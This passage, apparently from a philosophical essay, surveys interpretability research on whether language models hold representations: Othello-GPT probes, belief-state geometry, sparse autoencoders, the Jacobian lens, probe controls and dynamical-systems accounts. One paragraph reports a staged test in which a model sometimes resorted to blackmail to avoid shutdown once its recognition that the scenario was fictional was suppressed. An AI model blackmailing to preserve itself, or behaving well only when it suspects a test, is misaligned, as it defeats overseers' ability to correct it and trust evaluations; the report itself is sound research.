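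Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board had N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 edited positions, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. Every illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the lists were exactly right. The average was lower still, at 0.06 errors, on a second set of 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach. Those positions could not have been in the training data, which is further evidence against a look-up table.

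Li and colleagues also used edits to map which squares mattered to a given prediction. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that make the move legal. For the network trained on expert games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it was learning strategy.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes on the network trained on random games to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose move it is. These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty.

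The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t, and no weighted sum matches the product. The value of m alone doesn't predict the colour, because "mine" means black on half the turns and white on the other half. Over a whole game about half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 75% of the time, which is what the linear black-and-white probes scored.

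This kind of code suits the task because Othello's rules are the same for both players. A network that sorts discs into "mine" and "yours" can apply one rule on every turn. The code describes the board from the perspective of the player about to move, although the network itself plays for neither side. A disc that isn't flipped therefore changes its label with every move. This is close to what Andy Clark meant by an action-oriented representation, because the code sorts the discs by their bearing on the next move.

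The better labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and his co-authors added a fixed multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, and the average error was 0.10, about the same as with the earlier, more laborious method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave an average error of 0.02. They also traced part of how the network builds the code. Some attention heads attend only to every second move, and so collect one player's moves. A square stops being empty once someone plays on it, so gathering the earlier moves is enough to identify the empty squares. The probe's accuracy on empty squares rose from 76.8% to 98.9% across the first set of attention heads.

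Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of an Othello game onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer of the network than the correct board. If the network worked out the board and then computed the moves from it, the board should appear first. They suggest that when few squares remain empty, the network may have shortcuts that don't need the whole board. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The board representation seems to be one of several routes to the predictions, so it is incomplete to say that the network computes its moves from the board.

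The change of labels also shows that a negative result can mislead. Li and colleagues' linear probes failed because they tested for colour, and someone who stopped there could have concluded that the network had no simple record of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since examined the question in other language models, including some first trained on ordinary text, using new probing methods.

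### Belief states

In Othello, the moves so far determine the board, but in most sequences the past only makes some situations more likely than others, so a good predictor has to keep track of the probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers do this. It used data from hidden Markov models, simple random processes with a few internal states. At each step the process moves from one state to another and emits a symbol, and an observer sees only the symbols.

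Their introductory example is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who arrives at an unknown moment should give each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit to appear is a 1, which rules out the stage that always emits 0. The probability that the process was at the stage that always emits 1 is 1/3, and the probability that it was at the random stage and emitted a 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their total, 1/2, gives 2/3 and 1/3. The process has since moved on one stage, so the next digit is the random one with probability 2/3, the fixed 0 with probability 1/3, and the fixed 1 with probability 0.

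Those three numbers are a belief state, meaning the probabilities an ideal observer would infer. The term does not imply that the network has beliefs. In general, if η is the current list of probabilities and T(x) is the table of probabilities that each state transition occurs and emits the symbol x, the new belief state is ηT(x) divided by the sum of its entries.

A belief state contains more than the odds on the next symbol. Suppose a sequence repeats a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random digit, in that order. An observer who sees 1 and then 0 should think the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next, while one who sees 0 and then 1 can be certain that the random digit comes next. Both should give even odds on the next digit, but the second observer knows that the digit after it will be 0, whereas the first should expect a 1 with probability 3/4. Shai and colleagues argue that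 a network trained only to predict the next symbol should still keep this distinction, because it can affect a prediction a few symbols later.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Plotted this way, the belief states for Mess3, a process with three states and three symbols, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the three probabilities. This map is a probe that predicts a point instead of a label. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually over training. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, every point collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

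A second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds on the next symbol. The predicted arrangement appeared in all the layers of the trained network taken together, but not in any single layer. The distances between the network's states fitted the distances between ideal belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They fitted differences in next-symbol odds much less well (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction.

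This is stronger evidence of structure than most probing studies offer. The usual worry about structural representation is that some correspondence is easy to find, but here the theory specified an intricate arrangement before anyone looked. The evidence is only about information and structure, though, because Shai and colleagues did not edit the activations to see whether predictions changed, and they point out that they did not test whether the network uses these states to perform the updates. Their processes had three to five hidden states. Natural language would require far more hidden states than a residual stream has dimensions, so a language model could at best hold a compressed version of the belief states. A linear code isn't inevitable either, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the task with the 36 belief states without one.

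The theory also applies to Othello. In a game with nothing hidden, the position determines which continuations are possible, so the belief states are just the board positions. On this view, Othello-GPT tracks the board because an optimal predictor of its training data would have to.

### Features and circuits

The methods described so far require a researcher to know in advance what to look for, which is reasonable for a model trained on a board game but much less so for one trained on a large part of the internet. A sparse autoencoder needs only the activations. It is a small extra network that converts each list of activations h into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from f. In the standard version, f = ReLU(Ah + a), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the reconstruction is Bf + c. Training adjusts A, B, a and c to keep the reconstruction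 close to h and the sum of the features small.

The list is longer than h because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can store more concepts than it has units if the concepts' directions overlap and only a few are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to one direction, which is a column of B. A researcher or another language model then looks at the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". Choosing the name last instead of first doesn't make it more reliable. If a feature's strongest inputs are all pictures of furry dogs, choosing between "dog" and "fur" is as hard as before.

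Circuit tracing adds the connections between features. For a single prompt, the researcher approximates the network's steps as linear, estimates how much each feature contributed to each later feature and to the output, and draws the largest contributions as a graph. The graph comes closer than a list of features to showing how the network uses them, but only for that prompt. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced one of the company's Claude models adding two-digit numbers. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school, so a researcher can't simply ask a model what its internal states represent. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare the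 model's answer to cases in which people sincerely give a fictitious account of their own mental processes.

### What a model is disposed to say

Even so, a model does seem able to report some of its internal states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) set out to identify these states, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what an activation would tend to make the model say. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it describes how a very small change to the residual stream at one layer and word would change the final layer, both at that word and at every later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over many positions in a thousand texts. The average, J, describes the effect a change has in general rather than in one particular context.

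To read an activation h, researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's own last step, which turns final-layer numbers into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. This gives a ranked list of tokens that h makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Unlike a probe, the method needs no labelled examples, and it finds directions by their effects on output rather than by correlation.

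One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and the lens ranked "spider" highly in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed to "6".

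Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. This suggests that the "ant" direction doesn't already contain a bit of "6", because if it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

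The researchers also tested whether one direction could serve many purposes. When they replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction while the model processed prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, it gave the answer for China each time. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Failures were concentrated among concepts that the lens had hardly detected. The results are mixed, but where the swap works it answers Ramsey's demand well, because many different later processes use the same internal state as a stand-in for the country.

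About 25 lens directions are active at once, and together they explain less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the unstated middle steps without using the lens, then split each probe's direction into a part that lay along the lens directions and a remainder. Swaps along the first part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swaps along the much larger remainder did so in 28%. The latter figure fell to 6% when they held the relevant lens directions at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect came through those directions. Most of what a probe responds to may therefore play little part in the reasoning that the researcher wants to explain, which is a problem for anyone who relies on probes alone.

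The experiment most relevant to representation used short passages in Spanish. The lens listed "Spanish" about equally often across tasks. The researchers then replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected an inserted French sentence.

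Harding's criterion of use is relative to a task, and this result shows why it has to be. The state carries the same information in both tasks, but the model uses it only to report the passage's language, not to write in that language. The model must therefore also carry the language in some other form that the swap did not change. After the swap, there is no single answer to whether the network represents the passage as Spanish, because one vehicle has the wrong value and causes the errors that value predicts, while another is still correct.

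A broader test showed a similar split between tasks. The researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over a wide band of layers, the model could barely answer questions with an unstated middle step, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

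The method can also detect concepts that don't appear in a model's output. In a staged scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional" at early positions in the prompt. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the directions for about thirty such words. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds, but its good behaviour had evidently depended partly on recognising that the scenario was artificial.

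Gurnee and colleagues compare these findings to global workspace theory, on which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the human counterpart as the brain activity that a person can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. The researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, accept many of the parallels but also stress the differences. For example, the model has no body and almost none of the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought going in a brain.

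The claim about representation doesn't depend on the comparison with brains. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the second Othello study, repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives an approximate view of it. He is less sure about the finer details of its structure, and he expects the lens to miss things and give false positives. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies the same lens to vision models and reports that their directions approximately match those of language models, up to a rotation. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so if the result holds up, concepts have similar positions relative to one another in both kinds of model, even though the individual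 numbers differ.

The lens can only output single tokens from the model's vocabulary. Nanda gives the example of the number 22 in a model that reads each digit separately. The model probably has a direction for twenty-two, but there is no single token for the lens to output. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, which the reader has to connect. The lens also doesn't show how the listed concepts relate to each other. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues can't make sense of the top words, and they don't know whether those lists are noise or accurate readings of something that has no one-word name.

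## Why a successful reading may still be wrong

A reading that predicts well can still be wrong, and the error is harder to notice than when a tool returns a list of unrelated words. Other readings may fit the same activations, in which case those activations can't show which reading is true. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. For example, a probe that seems to have found which side of the field a fly ball will land on may have found only which way the ball left the bat. More recordings of ordinary fly balls won't help, because those balls land on the side they were hit toward. Researchers could tell the two readings apart by testing the probe on balls that the wind blows back across the field.

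### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe may score well because the probe, rather than the network, has learned the task. If a layer preserves everything about the input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict the random tags. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

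Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

- Linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- Probe with one hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The second probe is very slightly more accurate on the real task, but it learns random answers almost as well, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe did better with random answers (93.0%) than with the correct ones (92.3%). Shrinking the second probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its part-of-speech selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

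Controls can also change a conclusion about which layer holds the information. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to identify.

Low selectivity means that researchers can't tell whether the probe has exploited something irrelevant, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. It doesn't show that the network lacks the information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that Hewitt and Liang's control gives "love" the same tag every time, although the word can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it unlike a real language task.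 *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on the control, even though other tests suggested that it did little learning of its own. A network that encodes word identity helps any probe to memorise, so the control score depends partly on the network. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, prefer to count the bits needed to describe the labels given the activations, which penalises complicated probes.

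The basic idea has survived these objections, and researchers can design a control for whichever shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an internal state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model answer directly. Earlier states help more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

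### Truth and negation

A control can show that the information comes from the network, but not that the researcher has named it correctly. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns classifiers trained on language models' activations to separate true sentences from false ones, which several groups built partly in the hope of detecting lies. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such classifiers in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) and found that they failed on negated sentences. A classifier that had learned to label sentences like "Paris is in France" as true could not reliably classify "Paris is not in Spain", so it had not learned to detect truth in general.

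Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported more encouraging results in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024). Using simple, unambiguous statements, they found that a model's activations for true and false statements separated along linear directions, and that shifting the activations along such a direction could make the model treat a false statement as true. Bürger and colleagues then offered an explanation that fits both results, finding that truth takes up a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true from false whether or not the sentence is negated, and the other reverses when the sentence contains a "not".

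A small example shows how this could make a probe give wrong answers. Let τ be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the network has two activations, τ and 2τp. The second depends on a product, as disc colour did in Othello-GPT. Ordinary true sentences produce (1, 2) and ordinary false ones produce (−1, −2), so a probe trained only on these might add the first activation to twice the second. An ordinary true sentence would then score 5, but a true negated sentence, which produces (1, −2), would score −3, and the probe would classify it as false. If the training set had included both kinds of sentence, the second activation would have been useless, because it is 2 for half of the true sentences and −2 for the other half. The probe would have relied on the first and been right every time.

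The representationalist's remedy is to test on sentences that separate truth from its rivals. Negation does this for one rival. Another is whatever most people would say, which agrees with truth on nearly every simple statement about cities. Separating those two would require a set of common misconceptions. Levinstein also co-wrote, with Goldstein, the argument that language models represent the world, so he evidently doesn't think that a failed lie detector rules that out.

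### Features in untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels, so researchers can't test it by randomising the labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead. They trained autoencoders on several Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread.

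They then scored the features with a standard automated method. A separate language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes an explanation of the feature. It then uses the explanation to predict whether the words marked in other passages activate the feature. The more often it predicts correctly, the more interpretable the feature is supposed to be.

For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was clearer for the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave the trained network new random noise for every occurrence of a word, so the network could not detect that a word had appeared before.

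The random networks had features that are easy to describe and that a network can have without training. One responded to the word "trainers", another to "papers", and another to "Stark", as in Tony Stark. Suppose the input x is a mixture Dz, where z is a list of features of which only a few are active at once. Multiplying x by random weights W gives WDz, a different mixture of the same few features, and an autoencoder can still separate them. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible cause, and also have some evidence that random networks make their inputs sparser.

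Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores had not captured. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as you would expect if they were becoming more abstract. In the random models, features in later layers mostly still responded to only one word or a few. The researchers therefore do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks. They recommend comparing every result with a random network and developing better measures of abstraction.

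Harding's criterion of use would also help here. The "trainers" feature carries information about the word, but a random network performs no task, so removing the feature can't make it perform worse. Editing a feature that a trained network uses should have a specific effect.

### Maps that do the computing

Interventions can mislead too. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm for a task and looks for its variables inside the network. This requires an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold one of the variables. The researcher replaces those numbers with the ones computed from a different input, converts the list back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. The intervention succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The success rate is called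 interchange intervention accuracy.

The map is usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, unrestricted maps can perfectly match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it. Roughly, a flexible enough map can then identify the two inputs involved in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and supply activations that make the network output that answer.

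Their experiments went further than the proof, because they included networks that could not do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two friends, Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the order of the names. An eight-layer non-linear map matched this algorithm to a 410-million-parameter model nearly perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training began, although the model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Non-linear maps could also match the algorithm to two smaller models that never learned the task. A linear map came close to a perfect match only when the larger model was fully trained, and the map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

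One remedy is to test the map on new data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match broke down. Another remedy is to restrict the map, usually by requiring it to be linear, and this has a reasonable record so far. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, nobody has found a pretrained language model that holds such a variable in non-linear form, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do something like this.

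Sutter and colleagues also tend to favour linear maps, but they admit they can't formally justify the preference. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. This is much less of a risk when the same vector is added to the activations for every input, as Nanda and his co-authors did with Othello-GPT.

### More than one circuit

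Even with simple maps, different accounts of a network may fit the same behaviour. The function XOR is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. One way to compute it is to check whether at least one input is on (OR) and whether both are (AND), and to answer yes if OR is on and AND is off. A network with inputs A and B can do this with two hidden units, u = ReLU(A + B) and v = ReLU(2A + 2B − 1), and an output of 3u − 2v:

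| Inputs that are on | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If u counts as on at 1 or more and v counts as on only at 3, then u is OR and v is AND. If v counts as on at 1 or more and u only at 2, then u is AND and v is OR. Both readings fit every row of the table.

A researcher can decide between the two readings by intervening on the network. Suppose the researcher sets u to 2 and leaves v at 0. On the first reading, OR is on and AND is off, so the output should be on. On the second, AND is on and OR is off, so the output should be off. The network's output is 6, which is clearly on, so the first reading is right.

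More than one interpretation of the same network can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to check every possible sub-network, or circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. They also used interventions to test two candidate algorithms, and found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm. When they repeated the circuit search on networks of different sizes, no network had exactly one interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five.

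These numbers probably overstate the ambiguity. If several circuits can each compute XOR, the network may contain spare copies, and a correct description would list them all. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, which seems too strict for a network with redundant parts. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so an interpretation has few cases to get right. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, although the reduction levelled off after four functions.

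But the problem doesn't look confined to XOR. A larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, and preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including evidence that the parts it leaves out make no difference. They also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each helps predict and control the network. That may satisfy an engineer, but it moves the representationalist closer to Egan's view that everyday content is a gloss.

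### Good predictions without the expected model

A reading can be wrong because it assumes that a network must have learned whatever generated its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Newton's laws had generated the orbits, but the accuracy of the predictions doesn't show that the network learned about masses and forces, since Kepler predicted orbits very well using only geometric patterns.

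An inductive bias probe trains the network a little further on small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state of the system, then tests how the network generalises to new inputs. Although it is called a probe, it doesn't read activations. A network that organises its inputs by their true state should treat inputs that share a state alike.

After the orbit network had trained on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. It returned a different wrong formula for each of four other samples.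 The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true state directly.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello. In any new task about the board, a network should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for lists that lead to different boards. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. When Vafa and colleagues trained other networks to output the board itself, the boards often contained mistakes but still had the correct set of legal moves. The networks seemed to recover enough of the board to choose a legal move, and to group together different boards that allow the same legal moves.

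This is hard to reconcile with the earlier Othello studies only if "has a world model" means the same thing in both. Probes and edits showed that Othello-GPT carries information about the board and uses it to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether similar networks rely on the board when they learn something new. A network could use the board to predict moves without relying on it to learn something new, just as Claude used its representation of "Spanish" to name the language of a passage but not to continue the passage. Further training also changes a network's weights, so poor results afterwards are only indirect evidence about what it contained before. Still, a successful probe is not enough to show that a network has a general model of Othello.

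The remedy here is to test the network on new tasks before crediting it with a world model. Networks that did better on the inductive bias probe were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as judging which colour has more discs. Building in the right assumptions may also help. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and others, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network with his laws of motion built in. Vafa and colleagues chose a behavioural test partly because internal mechanisms are hard to understand and may not reflect what a network does with new data. Some researchers go further and propose studying behaviour first.

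### What the failures count against

These results are compatible with networks having representations. Heap and colleagues showed that a popular score can be high when a network has learned nothing, which is a reason to distrust the score but doesn't establish what a trained network contains. The orbit network lacks Newton's model of the solar system, though it may well represent the positions of the planets in some other way. The truth classifiers failed on negated sentences, and a better account of the same activations explained why.

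Hutto and Myin's argument doesn't depend on any of these failures, and the remedies don't answer it. They could accept that a probe is selective, that its map is linear and that its readings hold up on new data, and still deny that reliable covariation amounts to content. The experiments matter most to someone who already thinks activations can represent and wants to know which ones represent what. For that person, the strength of a claim to have found a representation depends on which alternative explanations the researcher has ruled out, and a high probe score rules out very few.

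## How behaviour is explained by coupling with an environment

Someone who denies that basic inner states have content still has to explain how an animal or a machine acts appropriately. Enactivists usually turn to dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. Most people who use this theory, such as astronomers who calculate orbits, have no particular view about minds.

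### States, attractors and coupling

The state of a system is the set of numbers you need, together with its law of change, to work out what the system will do next. The path the state traces as it changes is called a trajectory. A parameter is a number that appears in the law but that the law doesn't change. In the law dx/dt = x − x³ + p, for example, the state is a single number x, the parameter is p, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes.

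Suppose p is 0. If x starts at 0.5, its rate of change is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so x rises until it levels off at 1, where the rate is zero. Every positive starting point leads to 1 and every negative one to −1, so these two values are attractors. Zero is a repeller, because x will stay at exactly 0 but the slightest push sends it away. If p rises to 0.5, the attractor at −1 disappears and every trajectory leads to about 1.19. This kind of change is a bifurcation. A system that was resting at −1 will now move to 1.19, and if p then returns to 0, it will settle at 1 instead of going back to −1, so its state depends on what p was in the past.

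*The dynamics of perception and action* applies this vocabulary to people bouncing a ball on a racquet, braking a vehicle or walking around obstacles. An attractor is a stable way of doing the task, a repeller is a state that people avoid, and a bifurcation is a switch from one kind of behaviour to another.

Two systems are coupled when the state of each one sets parameters in the other's law. The usual way of writing this down comes from Randall Beer, who studies simulated animals. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, models an agent and its environment as a pair:

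- Agent: dxₐ/dt = A(xₐ; S(xₑ))
- Environment: dxₑ/dt = E(xₑ; M(xₐ))

Here xₐ and xₑ are the states of the agent and the environment, and A and E are their laws of change. S, for sensing, converts the environment's state into parameters of the agent's law, and M, for acting, converts the agent's state into parameters of the environment's law. For an outfielder who follows the optical rule, S turns the positions of ball and player into an image, and M turns the player's muscle activity into a change of position. In this scheme, a sensory input changes the direction in which the agent's state is already moving, rather than putting the agent into a state that corresponds to the input. The same input can therefore have different effects at different times.

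Beer describes an agent as fitting its environment when their joint trajectories satisfy some constraint. For the outfielder, the constraint might be that the player is within reach of the ball when it comes down.

Using coupled equations to describe an agent and its environment doesn't commit a researcher to enactivism. In *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, Weinstein (2025) presents a discrete-time version in which the agent's internal state selects a motor command, the command changes the external state, and a sensor reading of the new external state updates the internal state. He points out that control theory and reinforcement learning use the same model with different notation. He also objects that the model's "external" state includes the agent's own body, so an agent that grew a limb would need a new set of external states, and the model provides no rule for getting from the old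 set to the new one.

In the general sense, a dynamical system is anything with states and a law for getting from one to the next. This includes the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. Beer concedes in a later essay, *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, that the mathematical idea alone is too weak to be a theory of anything. Any argument against representation therefore has to come from the details of particular systems.

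### The Watt governor

In 1995, van Gelder offered James Watt's centrifugal governor, a part of a steam engine, as a model of how cognition might work without representations. Philosophers have argued about this system more than any other. Three years later, *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) defended the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems".

A steam engine has to turn its flywheel at a constant speed even though the load and the steam pressure vary. Watt geared a vertical spindle to the flywheel and hung two hinged arms from the spindle, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

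Van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to adjust the valve, adjust it, and start again. In that machine, the stored measurement would plainly represent the speed. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps. Its arms obey

d²θ/dt² = s² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, s is the speed of the spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r is a constant for friction. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is the drag at the hinge. When the arms have settled, both the acceleration and the friction term are zero. Dividing what remains by sin θ gives cos θ = g/(l × s²).

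If the arms are 0.5 metres long and the spindle turns at 6 radians per second (about 57 turns a minute), cos θ is 9.81/18 = 0.545, so the arms settle at about 57 degrees. At 7 radians per second they settle at about 66 degrees. Below about 4.4 radians per second the formula gives an impossible cosine, greater than 1, and the arms hang straight down; the change at that speed is a bifurcation.

The spindle's speed is a parameter in the law for the arms, and the arms' angle, which acts through the valve, is a parameter in the law for the engine. In Beer's notation, S is the gearing and M is the linkage.

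Van Gelder gave four arguments against saying that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed, and Bechtel answers each of them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. Van Gelder argued that people explain the governor well without mentioning representations, and that a mere correlation between angle and speed would not amount to representation. He also denied that there is a proper correlation. Suppose the load suddenly drops and the spindle speeds up from 6 to 7 radians per second. For a moment the arms are still at 57 degrees, the angle for 6. They start to swing towards 66, but as they rise the valve closes and the engine slows, so the angle they are heading for changes before they reach it. He thought his deepest argument was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, and that representation is too simple a relation to describe this.

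Bechtel replies that the usual explanations may not use the word "representation" but do contain the idea. A flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly. Watt added the arms because they turn the speed into a form that the linkage can use, and someone who didn't understand the machine would need to be told this first. Bechtel doesn't see the lag as a problem either, because representations are often late. A late representation is partly wrong, but any theory of representation has to allow for error. As for mutual influence, he sees no reason why a state can't represent something and help to change it at the same time.

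Bechtel seems right about the lag and the feedback. A driver who brakes after looking at the speedometer changes its reading, and nobody takes this to show that the speedometer doesn't represent speed. The argument about explanation is harder to answer. The arm angle carries information about the speed, the valve uses the information, and the angle can be wrong, so it would do fairly well on Harding's three criteria. But it also looks a lot like Ramsey's doorbell wire. The equation for the arms lets you predict the angle at every moment, and adding that the angle stands for the speed doesn't improve the prediction, though it does explain why Watt put the arms there.

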